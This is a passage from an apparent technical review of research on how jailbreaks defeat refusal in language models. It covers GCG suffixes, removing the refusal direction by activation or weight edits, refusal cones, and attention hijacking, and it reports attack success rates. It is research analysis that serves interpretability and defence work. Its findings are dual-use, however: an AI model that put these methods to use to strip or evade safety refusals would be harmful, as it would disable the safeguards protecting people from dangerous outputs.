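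The second result is also automatic for three of the five attacks. According to the paper's appendix, GCG, AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer keep the original request and put text around it. The alignment matches the request's tokens with themselves, so X′ is nonzero only at the padded positions. U is nonzero only where X′ is zero, so removing the U component from G doesn't change its inner product with X′. The ratio is therefore exactly 1 for any model, apart from small deviations if the added text changes how the tokenizer splits the request.

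In the two-dimensional example, the first coordinate can stand for the request and the second for the padding, with G = (3, 4) and R = (0, 4) as before. An attack that only adds text might have X′ = (0, 2), which gives a ratio of 8/8 = 1. An attack that also rewrites the request might have X′ = (1, 2), which gives 8/11, or about 0.73.

The other two attacks, TAP and ReNeLLM, rewrite the request, so their ratios could have been lower. But U is a single direction, fixed at the start of the path. If the gradient turns as the prompt changes, for whatever reason, most of it will end up outside U and count towards R. A ratio near 1 therefore shows that the movement did not depend on that one direction, but the model's assessment of the harm may still have changed. For future work, Chen and colleagues list independent choices of Y and U, and comparisons with failed attacks and harmless edits.

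They also split R into contributions from different parts of the network. The most consistent contribution was the "terminal source", the part of Y that lies outside the subspace that U becomes by the final layer. They interpret it as a side channel that affects refusal without involving the harmful meaning. This interpretation depends on the same choice of U, since a single direction may leave out much of what the model uses to represent harm.

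#### How far along the path the attack succeeds

Chen and colleagues also recorded a measurement that doesn't have this problem, the earliest point on each path at which a judge counted the model's response as a successful jailbreak. This point was often within the first 5% of the path for the two Qwen3 models, and typically between 20% and 60% of the way along for the Llama and Gemma models.

At the 5% point, each added embedding has 5% of its final norm. If the added text is as long as the request, the total change is about 5% of the request's norm, similar to the image perturbations. Of these jailbreak results, this one comes closest to the small-norm premise.

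A small embedding can still have a large effect, because these models normalise the vector at each position before every attention layer, dividing it by roughly its own size. Apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero, the first attention layer receives the same input whether an embedding is at 5% of its length or at full length. The norm of a change to the embeddings can therefore greatly understate its effect.

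The judge also checked only whether the response was a refusal. Partly scaled embeddings might produce an irrelevant response, which the judge would count as a success.

#### The safety–utility theorem

Chen and colleagues also prove that removing refusal-escape directions completely can conflict with keeping a model useful. Let E be the combined effect of the attention layers and the small per-position networks on these directions, as a function of the input embeddings. The theorem has four conditions:

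1. A region of harmful inputs and a region of benign inputs both lie inside one connected open region Ω of embedding space. Both contain small balls of inputs, not just isolated points, and all the relevant functions are analytic on Ω, which means that a power series describes them near every point.
2. Removing the directions throughout the harmful region requires E to equal a particular function E_h there.
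3. Preserving the model's benign behaviour requires E to equal a particular function E_b in the benign region.
4. E_h and E_b are not the same function on Ω.

Under these conditions, no choice of the model's parameters meets both requirements exactly.

The proof uses the fact that if two analytic functions on a connected region are equal on a small ball, they are equal on the whole region. Since E equals E_h on the harmful region, it equals E_h on all of Ω, including the benign region. But E also equals E_b on the benign region, so E_h and E_b must be the same function, which contradicts the fourth condition.

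The theorem depends on the word "exactly". An analytic function that is zero on one interval is zero everywhere, but one that is very small there can be large elsewhere. For example, e^(10(x − 2)) is below 0.00005 for all x up to 1 and is about 22,000 at x = 3. So the theorem does not rule out a model that makes R very small for harmful inputs and behaves normally on benign ones. Chen and colleagues say that this may be enough in practice, and that they have not proved the fourth condition for every real model. The third condition is also strict, because many different functions could produce equally good answers to benign questions.

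The first condition is a further obstacle to applying the proof to token attacks. Text prompts up to a given length form a finite set of points in embedding space, and an analytic function can take any chosen values at finitely many points. The proof therefore does not apply if a model has to meet the two requirements only on real text. It does apply when an attacker can choose any embeddings in the region, as with soft prompts.

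## Whether the refusal direction is a shared normal

A suffix changes a model's activations differently for each request, so it isn't a universal perturbation in the sense used for images. Someone who can edit the activations directly can add the same vector every time. Arditi and colleagues did this in 13 open chat models and found that one direction per model was enough to switch refusals off or on. That direction is the strongest candidate for a normal that different prompts share.

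### Finding the direction

The 13 models have between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters and come from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. For each model, Arditi and colleagues computed the difference between the average activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones, at every layer and every template token after the instruction.

This gives one candidate vector r for each layer and position. To choose among them, the team used 32 more instructions of each kind and a score close to the g of the opening boundary, the log-odds that the response starts with a token typical of refusals. They chose the candidate whose removal lowered the score most on harmful instructions, under three conditions:

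- adding it made the average score positive on harmless instructions;
- removing it hardly changed the model's next-token probabilities on harmless instructions;
- it came from the first 80% of the layers, because a vector from the last layers might only block particular words, such as the "I" of "I cannot".

The team removed the direction by replacing each activation x with x − (r̂·x)r̂, where r̂ is r divided by its length, at every layer and position. They added it by replacing x with x + r at every position, but only at the layer that r came from.

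### What removing and adding it did

With the direction removed, the average log-odds of a refusal on harmful instructions ranged from −4.2 for Qwen 72B, a probability of about 1.4%, to −14.4 for Gemma 2B. With the direction added, the averages on harmless instructions ranged from 0.1 for Llama 3 70B, which is close to even odds, to 7.7 for Llama 3 8B. These averages are all positive because the selection required it. On separate test instructions, adding the direction also made models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

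The team also made the removal permanent by editing the weights, which is mathematically equivalent. The table gives attack success rates for the edited models on 159 requests from the HarmBench benchmark.

| Model | Unedited model | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
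| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Universal GCG suffixes did about as well on the smallest models, with 20.0% on Llama 2 7B and 73.3% on Qwen 7B. The edit had little effect on most tests of general ability, lowering scores by less than 1% on average, but every edited model did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods.

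Llama 2's default system prompt, which includes instructions to avoid harmful answers, restored most of the refusals lost by removing the refusal direction. The same prompt had little effect on the edited Qwen models. Across 12 system prompts, the attack success rate averaged 30% for Llama 2 7B, with a standard deviation of 23 points, and 77% for Qwen 7B, with a standard deviation of 6 points. So with some system prompts, Llama 2 can still refuse without this direction. The direction is shared across requests, but its effect depends on the rest of the input.

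### The same vector for every prompt

Removal subtracts more from activations that have a larger component along r, so the change varies between activations. Subtracting r itself changes every activation by the same vector, and it worked about as well. In Llama 3 8B, both methods cut the share of harmful instructions refused from 95% to 1%, and an automated judge rated about 85% of the responses unsafe with either method.

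Subtraction raised the model's average loss on its own ordinary responses from 0.20 to 0.44, while removal raised it only to 0.21. Harmless prompts have only a small component along r, so subtracting the whole vector pushes them out of their usual range.

Subtracting r is therefore a true universal perturbation of the activations. It resembles Gao and Oates's attack, which also adds one vector at every position, but to the embeddings. Nobody can subtract r by typing a prompt. Whether token attacks have a similar effect is a separate question.

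The vector may not be small, either. Since r is the difference between the average harmful and harmless activations, subtracting it moves the first average to the second. For Llama 2 7B, *SOM Directions are Better than One* (Piras, Mura and colleagues, 2025) reports a distance of 8.82 between the two averages, while harmful activations typically lie 5.85 from their own average. The vector is thus about 1.5 times as long as that typical distance. For images, the relevant comparison was with the norm of the input, and these two figures aren't enough to calculate that ratio here.

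### Mean difference, normal and gradient

People often treat the refusal direction as the normal of the boundary between refusing and answering, but three different vectors are involved:

- the mean difference, which depends only on the centres of the two groups;
- the normal of a fitted linear boundary, which also depends on how each group spreads;
- the gradient of the model's own refusal score, which depends on what the later layers do with the activation.

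A two-dimensional example shows how the first two come apart. Suppose that harmful activations have the average (1, 1) and harmless ones (−1, −1), so the mean difference is (2, 2). Both groups are normally distributed and equally common, with covariance diag(4, 1), which means a variance of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The linear boundary with the fewest errors has a normal proportional to the inverse covariance times the mean difference:

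(2/4, 2/1) = (0.5, 2).

The normal of the best boundary is about 31 degrees from the mean difference, because the first axis is noisier and the boundary gives it less weight. This boundary misclassifies 13.2% of activations, compared with 18.6% for a boundary perpendicular to the mean difference.

Mistaking the mean difference for the boundary's normal matters less for an attacker. From the average harmful activation, the best boundary is 1.21 units away along its normal and 1.41 units away along the mean difference, so being 31 degrees off makes the step only 17% longer.

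The gradient can differ from both the mean difference and the fitted normal. If the later layers use only the second coordinate to decide whether to refuse, the gradient is (0, 1) everywhere, which is 45 degrees from the mean difference and 14 degrees from the fitted normal. The first coordinate would still help a probe tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, but changing it would not affect the response. Unlike the other two vectors, the gradient can vary from prompt to prompt. It gives the normal of the opening boundary, so the vision account requires the gradients to be similar across prompts.

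### How the three compare in real models

Correcting for the spread usually makes little difference to detecting harmful prompts. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), using the corrected direction instead of the mean difference improves F1, a measure of detection accuracy, by only 0.5 to 0.8. Llorente-Saguer likewise found that mean differences were near-optimal for separating harmful prompts in 12 models, even though the shape of the activations varied widely between models.

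Similar detection scores don't imply similar directions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares mean differences with the normals of fitted classifiers, though for compassion and honesty rather than refusal. The average cosine between the two was 0.98 or 0.99 for compassion. For honesty in a Qwen model, where the two groups overlapped more, it was 0.80, an angle of about 37 degrees. *Refusal Steering* (2025) corrects refusal vectors for the spread of the non-refusing group and reports that this makes them generalise better across prompts.

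The closest evidence on the gradient comes from vectors trained through the model's output. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) compared the mean difference with two such vectors in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. One was trained to make responses with the wanted behaviour more likely, and the other was trained on pairs of contrasting responses. The three vectors had pairwise cosines of 0.10 to 0.42, so they were 65 to 84 degrees apart.

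Yet the vectors worked through almost the same parts of the network. Cheng and colleagues measured how much each connection between components contributed to a vector's effect. For the mean-difference vector, about a tenth of the connections preserved 85% of the effect. The sets of connections for different vectors overlapped by roughly 90%, and each vector still worked well when limited to a set chosen for another vector. Random sets twice as large preserved less than 10% of the effect.

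Vectors at such wide angles can have similar effects if each has some component along a common normal. If two unit vectors each have cosine c with the normal and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is c². A cosine of 0.10 between them would give c ≈ 0.32, so a step along either vector would have to be about three times as long as a step along the normal to reach the boundary.

Another problem with the mean difference is that its two groups of prompts differ in harmfulness as well as in whether the model refuses, and harm recognition is partly a separate signal from refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, varied these groups in Gemma 2 9B. The usual direction runs from harmless prompts that the model answered to harmful ones that it refused. When they replaced the harmful prompts with harmless ones that the model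 refused by mistake, the new direction had a cosine of only about 0.10 with the usual one. The direction from harmful prompts that the model answered to harmful ones that it refused had a cosine of 0.47 with the usual one.

All these directions point from the answering side to the refusing side, so they would point the same way if each were the normal of a single flat boundary. The direction for mistaken refusals varied more when the team recomputed it from other samples, but not enough to explain a cosine of 0.10. Much of the usual direction must reflect harm rather than refusal.

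### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. Joad and colleagues computed a separate mean difference for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete questions, requests for abilities that the model lacks, and questions that treat it as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the mean differences for two categories typically had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Mean differences computed from new samples of the same category had cosines above 0.95.

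The published cosines are enough to run the singular-value test from vision on these 11 directions. The two largest squared singular values are about 6.7 and 1.9, so two dimensions account for 78% of the total of 11. If the 11 directions were unrelated, all the squared values would be close to 1.

Part of this similarity comes from the method, because for all but one category the team subtracted the average of the same pool of harmless prompts from the category's average. If the averages for two unrelated categories and the harmless pool formed an equilateral triangle, the two differences would be 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5. The cosines alone are therefore weak evidence of a shared refusal component, and the effect on behaviour is more informative.

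#### Adding the directions

At high strength, with a vector of length 100, each of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse between 88% and 100% of harmless prompts. At length 30, the refusal rate was 38% to 40% for the four directions unrelated to safety or policy, and 56% to 82% for the other seven. As Joad and colleagues say, the directions have different effects at moderate strength, which become nearly identical as strength increases.

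The choice of direction also affected the reason Gemma gave for refusing. In a sample of 25 harmful prompts, the direction for questions that treat the model as a person always made Gemma cite its limits as an AI, while the main safety direction always made it cite safety or ethics.

#### Removing the directions

Removing any one of the 11 directions, however, turned at most about 14% of Gemma's refusals into answers, and at most about 40% of Llama 3 8B's. In Qwen 7B, three of the directions each turned roughly half of the refusals or more into answers when removed, and most of the others had very little effect.

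A flat boundary with a single normal could produce this pattern. Suppose a model refuses whenever the first coordinate is above 2, and a prompt is at (4, 0). Take a direction 60 degrees from the normal, (0.5, 0.87). Subtracting four units of it brings the first coordinate down to 2, and subtracting more crosses the boundary. Removing the direction subtracts only the prompt's component along it, which is two units. This moves the prompt to (3, −1.73), which is still a refusal. An experimenter can make up for a poor angle by adding or subtracting a longer vector, but can't choose how much removal subtracts.

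One direction can reverse most refusals of many kinds, but its success depends heavily on which prompts are averaged to compute it. Joad and colleagues' main table credits a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories with reversing 69.5% to 87.1% of refusals, but according to the appendix, those figures came from directions computed in other ways. Qwen's used 32 harmful prompts from a single dataset, while Llama's and Gemma's were the best of five attempts with short questions that the models clearly refused. The simple mixture would have been strong evidence for a shared core if it had reached those rates, but it averaged between 35% and 46%. The ordinary direction for the dataset behind Qwen's 87.1% reversed only 12.5%.

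### Refusal cones

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging. They started from a random unit vector and adjusted it to meet three goals: removing it should make the model answer harmful prompts, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it should leave responses to harmless prompts unchanged.

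In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, subtracting the optimised vector caused more jailbreaks on average than subtracting a mean difference of the same length. Removing the optimised vector also caused 40% less damage on TruthfulQA. If the mean difference were the normal of a flat boundary, no other vector of the same length could move prompts further towards that boundary.

Wollschläger and colleagues also found an effective direction perpendicular to the mean difference. A step perpendicular to the normal of a flat boundary would have no effect, so the mean difference can't be the whole normal. In Gemma 2 2B, however, removing either direction weakened the other in later layers, so the two were not independent. A vector can therefore be perpendicular to the mean difference at one layer and still act through it in later ones.

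The team then looked for whole regions of refusal directions. They optimised N perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, b_N so that every combination

λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero,

controlled refusal. These combinations form a cone. Negative values of λ are excluded because reversing a refusal direction would promote answers. In each cone, the team sampled 256 directions and tested what happened when they removed them. They found working cones with up to five dimensions in every model. As the dimension rose, more of the sampled directions failed, and this happened faster in smaller models.

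A five-dimensional cone of refusal directions is compatible with a single normal. Suppose the boundary is flat with normal n, and choose five perpendicular vectors that each have a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with n. Every direction in their cone has a cosine of at least 1/√5 with n, so a step along it reaches the boundary within √5, or about 2.2, times the shortest distance. The weakest directions would be the basis vectors at the edges of the cone, and they would get weaker as the number of dimensions grew. Wollschläger and colleagues observed that the basis vectors tend to degrade first.

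A single normal explains the removal tests less convincingly. If an activation's refusal component lies entirely along n, removing one of these basis vectors takes away only a fifth of that component. The experiments repeated the removal at every layer, so the total effect may be larger.

#### Independent directions

A stricter test gives better evidence for several mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues call two directions representationally independent if removing one from the activations doesn't change their cosine with the other at any layer. They added this independence as a goal and found several directions nearly independent of the mean difference and of each other. Removing any one of these caused far more jailbreaks than removing a random vector, though the directions found later had weaker effects.

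In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of the independent directions together caused more jailbreaks, and removing four or more caused more than removing the mean difference alone. Removing several mean differences taken from different layers produced no such increase. This suggests that the independent directions affect different parts of the refusal mechanism. They were all trained on the same target responses, which may have limited how different they could be.

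### Several closely related directions

Piras and colleagues argue that requiring directions to be perpendicular may discard useful ones. They fitted a self-organising map, a grid of points that spreads out to cover the data, to the activations of 4,000 harmful prompts. Subtracting the average harmless activation from each of the map's 16 points gave 16 directions. With a single point, the map would settle near the average harmful activation, and the method would reduce to the ordinary mean difference.

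An automated search then selected two to seven of the 16 directions to remove together. The table compares the best result for each model with the result of removing a single mean difference, on the 159 HarmBench requests that Arditi and colleagues used.

| Model | Single mean difference | Several directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.1% | 88.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 81.1% | 88.1% |
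| Qwen 14B | 74.8% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 88.1% | 93.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.0% | 96.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.9% | 96.3% |
| Mistral 7B with a representation-based defence | 5.0% | 25.8% |

The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of extra directions. Piras and colleagues tried up to 512 combinations of directions on validation prompts and kept the best, and their table reports only the best result across six choices of how many directions to use. They also couldn't reproduce Arditi and colleagues' 22.6% for Llama 2 7B, so their single-direction baseline may be weak for that model. But the search can't easily explain the 73-point gap in Llama 3 8B, where two directions were enough to reach 82.4%.

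Many of the 16 directions were moderately or strongly aligned with one another and with the mean difference. Some of this alignment arises because they are all calculated by subtracting the same harmless average. Removing seven of the directions in Llama 2 7B reduced the distance between the harmful and harmless averages from 8.82 to 2.18, and the average distance of harmful activations from their own average from 5.85 to 1.25. Removal therefore erased most of the differences among harmful prompts as well as most of the difference between harmful and harmless ones.

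### How many shared directions the vision account allows

These results contradict the claim that one direction explains all refusals, but they are consistent with the flat model from vision, which allows the normals to spread over a subspace of a hundred dimensions or more. The refusal studies describe cones of up to five dimensions and sets of up to seven directions, while the activations in the Qwen 2.5 models that Wollschläger and colleagues tested have 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions.

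The evidence is consistent with a low-dimensional subspace of normals but doesn't establish one. The experiments average over groups of prompts or optimise a vector for many prompts at once, so they find directions that work for a group. An equivalent of the singular-value test on images would take the gradient of the refusal score at each harmful prompt, at one layer and token position, and compute the singular values of the matrix of these gradients. If a few were large and the rest small, the normals would be shared in the same sense as for images.

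### All harmful prompts start on the same side

Jailbreaks suit the flat model better than images do in one respect. The theorem for images leaves open whether v or −v works, but a jailbreak only has to move prompts one way, from refusing to answering. Arditi and colleagues excluded harmful prompts from their validation and test sets if the model's log-odds favoured an answer, so the remaining ones all started on the refusing side.

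This makes short universal perturbations easier to explain without curvature. Suppose the boundary normals for all harmful prompts point from refusing to answering and lie in a cone with five perpendicular basis vectors of equal length. The sum of the basis vectors then has a cosine of at least about 0.45 with every normal. If each boundary is flat and no prompt is more than one unit from its boundary, a single vector of length about 2.2 makes the model answer all of them. The flat-model theorem for images, with 100 dimensions and unknown signs, gave a bound of 165.

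Real prompts also differ in their distance from the boundary. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing one refusal direction in increasing doses, both when models reply in conversation and when they act through tools. In every model where both kinds of refusal broke down, tool-use refusals did so at a lower dose. Even if all the normals are the same, a fixed vector has to be long enough to move the most distant prompts across the boundary.

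Prompts that start on the same side of the boundary can still have different normals. If the refusing region were a ball, prompts near opposite sides would have opposite normals, and the shortest way out for one would take the other deeper in. Moving every prompt by a vector longer than the ball's diameter would still take them all out. Since r is long compared with the spread of harmful activations, its success on nearly all prompts doesn't rule out such a shape. A better test would be to subtract shorter multiples of r and record which prompts change first.

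## Why one jailbreak works on many prompts

Some jailbreak suffixes work on hundreds of different requests, even though typing text can't add a fixed vector to a model's activations. There are two main explanations. Under the *shift* explanation, which matches the one from vision, the attack moves every prompt's activation by roughly the same vector, which carries most of them across the boundary between refusing and answering. Under the *overwriting* explanation, the attack's effect on the activation far outweighs the request's, so different requests end in a similar state on the answering side.

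Only a shift needs shared normals. If the attack replaces each prompt's state, it doesn't matter in which direction the nearest boundary was.

### A toy case

Suppose a model gives each request a refusal score and answers if the score is below 3. Three requests have scores of 4, 6 and 8. One attack lowers every score by 4. Another replaces each score with a weighted average of that score and 1, with 80% of the weight on 1, so the new score is 0.2 times the old one plus 0.8.

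| Score without attack | After a shift of −4 | After mixing in 80% of a constant 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 4 | 2.4 |

The model answers two of the three requests under the shift and all three under the mixing. Both attacks lower the scores by 4 on average, so the average change doesn't distinguish them. The shift lowers every score by 4, while the mixing lowers them by 2.4, 4 and 5.6, with larger drops for higher starting scores. A plot of new scores against old ones would have a slope of 1 for the shift and 0.2 for the mixing.

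The two attacks also fail differently. A shift that is too short still works on the requests with the lowest scores, but if the mixing constant were 4 instead of 1, the new scores would be 4.0, 4.4 and 4.8, and the mixing attack would fail on all three requests.

A shift turns a whole activation a into a + v, and mixing turns it into (1 − s)a + su, where s is the share that the attack replaces and u is what it puts there. One could tell the two apart by recording the activations of many harmful prompts at one layer and token, with and without the same suffix. A shift would leave the distances between the prompts' activations unchanged, while mixing would multiply them by 1 − s.

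Arditi and colleagues edited activations in two ways, and each edit is a pure example of one mechanism, shift or overwriting. Subtracting the refusal direction shifts every activation by the same vector. Removing each activation's component along that direction sets the component to zero for every prompt, which completely overwrites the activation in one dimension. Each edit switched off nearly all refusals in Llama 3 8B, so either mechanism could be enough for a jailbreak.

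### How far suffixes push

The largest study of universal suffixes analyses them in terms of shifts. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) used GCG to make 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 suffixes for each of four small open models. They then tested each suffix on the 99 requests it wasn't optimised for.

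For each of these 990,000 pairs, they compared the activation a at the end of the instruction with the activation a′ at the same point after adding the suffix. With v as the refusal direction, they calculated three quantities:

- the refusal connectivity a·v, which is the request's starting score;
- the suffix push a·v − a′·v, which is how far the suffix lowers that score;
- the orthogonal shift, which is the length of the part of a′ − a that is perpendicular to v.

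For example, if v = (1, 0), a = (6, 1) and a′ = (2, 4), the starting score is 6, the push is 4 and the orthogonal shift is 3.

The team fitted a logistic regression for each model to predict which pairs would produce a jailbreak. The table gives the standardised coefficients. The explained variance is the share that these three quantities and their interactions account for.

| | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
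|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Explained variance | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

Push had the largest coefficient in every model but Vicuna. In Qwen, increasing push by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of a jailbreak by about 21 (e^3.05) if the other two quantities are average. In Llama 3.2, the same increase multiplies them by only about 3. The orthogonal shift mattered less, and the sign of its coefficient varied between models.

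A suffix was slightly more likely to transfer between requests with similar embeddings, but similarity of meaning accounted for less than 5% of the variance in every model. We would expect this if most requests share a normal, because a suffix that works for one request should then also work for an unrelated one. Overwriting would also make similarity unimportant.

The pattern of successes is evidence against complete overwriting. Some suffixes worked on many requests, but success also depended on the request. Some requests could be jailbroken with many suffixes, and others with almost none. If a suffix erased every trace of the request, it would work equally well on all requests.

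Suffixes transferred between requests most often in Qwen and much less often in Llama 3.2. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 also worked better on Qwen than suffixes made on Qwen did on Llama 3.2.

#### What the push does not explain

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues measured a suffix's push on a request and used it to predict whether the suffix would succeed on that same request. A suffix that stops a model from refusing a request will usually lower the refusal score for that request. The regression therefore locates the effect along the refusal direction, but it doesn't explain why one suffix works on many requests. Explaining that would require measuring a suffix's push on some requests and using it to predict success on others.

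The measurements also don't show whether the shift is the same vector for every request. Two requests can have equal pushes and equal orthogonal shifts even if their activations move in opposite directions perpendicular to v.

Experiments give some evidence that push helps cause jailbreaks to succeed. In Llama 3.2, rewarding push during the GCG search raised the average success rate from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings, but the strongest rewards lowered it to about 1%. In a smaller test, rewarding the orthogonal shift raised the rate from 1.5% to 2.7%. The team also reworded requests to change their starting scores. Requests with higher scores had fewer successful attacks, as expected, but the correlations were only −0.08 in Qwen and −0.18 in Llama 3.2.

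The regressions also give weak evidence of overwriting. On its own, the starting score predicted success only in Vicuna. Once the regression included push, a high starting score was clearly associated with less success in Qwen and Llama 2 as well. Both results would make sense if requests with high starting scores tend to receive larger pushes, which offset the disadvantage. In Llama 2, about 0.4 standard deviations of extra push would offset a starting score one standard deviation above average.

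Mixing would produce larger pushes for higher starting scores, as in the toy case, while a constant shift would not. This evidence is indirect. Each model had only 100 requests for estimating the effect of the starting score, and coefficients from logistic regressions with different variables are not strictly comparable. Plotting push against starting score for each suffix would settle the question with data the team already has.

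### How suffixes dominate attention

A suffix could overwrite a request by taking the model's attention away from it. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied this mechanism with 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma 2 2B. They optimised each suffix for a single request and tested it on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of them, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

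#### Knockout and patching

To find out where the suffix acts, the team took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked particular attention links in every layer. This method, called attention knockout, sets a link's attention score to minus infinity before the softmax, so its weight becomes zero. The jailbreaks consistently failed when the template tokens after the suffix could not attend to it, and occasionally failed when only the response tokens could not.

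One possible reason is that the suffix only needs to produce an agreeing first word. To check this, the researchers started the response with an agreeing phrase and again blocked the link to the template tokens. For most suffixes, over 60% of the jailbreaks still failed, so the suffix must do more than produce an agreeing first word.

The team also ran the reverse test on 300 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair made the same harmful request, one with a suffix that worked and one with a suffix that didn't. Copying the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful prompt into the failed one turned most of the failures into jailbreaks. Copying them at the first few tokens of the response as well turned a few more.

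These tests show that the jailbreak passes mainly through the template tokens, but they fit both explanations. Blocking the suffix removes whatever it adds, but also returns its share of attention to the request. Copying the attention outputs transfers both the suffix's contribution and whatever remains of the request's contribution.

#### The dominance score

Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore measured how much each part of the prompt contributes. At the last template token, the output Y of an attention layer is a sum of contributions from that token and all earlier ones. If Y_T is the total contribution of a group of tokens T, the dominance score of the group is

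(Y_T · Y) / ‖Y‖².

Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request contributes (1, −1), with no other contributions. Then Y = (4, 0), and the dominance is 12/16 = 0.75 for the suffix and 4/16 = 0.25 for the request. The dominance scores of all groups add up to 1, but a group whose contribution has a negative dot product with Y has a negative score.

In one example, the GCG suffix accounted for nearly all attention output in some later layers, while the request's share shrank from layer 7 onwards. Across 30 harmful requests, the dominance of GCG suffixes was more than 1.5 times that of other added text, including formatting instructions and a handwritten jailbreak. *Attention Slipping* (2025) describes a similar trend, in which attention to the harmful part of a request falls as a GCG search proceeds.

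More dominant suffixes also worked on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between dominance at layer 20 and the share of requests jailbroken was 0.55. Dominance in the first and last layers had no such correlation.

Unlike the push, dominance predicts success on requests other than the ones used to measure it. The correlation held when the team measured dominance on a single request, and when they used only prompts that the model had refused, so it is not just a side effect of successful jailbreaks.

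Rewarding attention from the template tokens to the suffix during the search raised the average share of requests jailbroken from 11% to 21% in Gemma 2, from 2% to 9% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 35% to 39% in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. This supports the idea that such attention helps make a suffix universal, though the small gain in Qwen suggests that other factors also limit universality.

#### Combining push and dominance

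Dominance measures how much the suffix contributes, but not whether it moves the model towards answering. For example, an instruction to write in capitals could dominate a prompt without jailbreaking the model. The push does measure the suffix's effect on refusal, though it doesn't show how the suffix produces that effect.

The mixing formula connects the two. If a suffix replaces a share s of the activation a with u, its push is

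s(a·v − u·v).

The push is large when the suffix replaces much of the activation with something that has a low refusal score. In the toy case, with s = 0.8 and a replacement score of 1, the pushes are 2.4, 4 and 5.6. Dominance roughly indicates s in one attention layer, but it doesn't equal s for the whole activation, which also contains the output of earlier layers and of the small per-position networks.

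Ben-Tov and colleagues also measured dominance along a fixed direction, the difference between the average attention outputs of successful and failed GCG attacks. Dominance measured this way had a similar relationship to universality. Suffixes that work on many requests therefore seem to make a large contribution in a similar direction across requests, which is part of what the shift explanation predicts.

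Another problem with complete overwriting is that a successful jailbreak answers the request, so information about the request must remain somewhere in the model's state. The suffix can still suppress the request at the template tokens, because the response tokens can get the topic by attending to the request directly.

### Do different prompts end in the same state?

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct published test of overwriting in *Unleashing the Unseen*. They gave a model a request alone, a suffix alone and the two together, and each time recorded the last hidden state, from which the model computes the scores for the next token. They then calculated how strongly the combined state correlated with each of the others. Zhang and colleagues used the same method on image classifiers.

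GCG suffixes strongly influenced the combined state, while a suffix of 20 exclamation marks had almost no influence on it. The results were clearest for soft prompts optimised on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. With two of these, the combined state correlated above 0.8 with the state for the suffix alone and below 0.3 with the state for the request alone.

A suffix that controls the model's style on harmless requests can still have little effect on its refusal of harmful ones. The team optimised two other soft prompts on harmless data only, one to make Llama 2 7B answer in verse and the other to make it answer point by point. Both worked on more than 90% of new harmless requests. On harmful requests, the point-by-point suffix produced jailbreaks 99% of the time, and the combined state followed the suffix more than the request. The verse suffix produced jailbreaks only 4% of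 the time, and the combined state had a correlation of 0.95 with the request alone.

These correlations look like overwriting, but the last hidden state is a poor place to test for it because that state mostly determines the next token. If a suffix makes the model begin every response with the same word, the final states will be similar whatever happened in earlier layers. Harmful requests without a suffix probably also have final states similar to one another, since the model starts most refusals the same way.

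Vision has the same complication. A universal perturbation is an exact shift of the pixels, yet the network's scores for the perturbed image depend mostly on the perturbation and hardly on the photograph. A shift at the input can therefore become overwriting at the output. A test for language models would have to compare activations in the middle layers, where the refusal direction has its effect.

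### Suffixes that imitate a steering vector

Researchers can also search for a suffix that produces a given shift in a model's activations. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) started with a steering vector, a vector that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. Akar added it at the template tokens in four layers, recorded the resulting activations, and used a version of GCG to search for a 20-token suffix that would reproduce them.

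The thesis covers two behaviours, answering in German and not refusing harmful requests. The vector for not refusing is the refusal direction with its sign reversed. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B on 30 prompts for German and 22 for refusal. An automated judge identified the harmful answers.

| Method | Answers in German | No refusal phrase | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the vector itself | 90% | 82% | 50% |
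| A separate suffix for each prompt | 87% | 91% | 27% |
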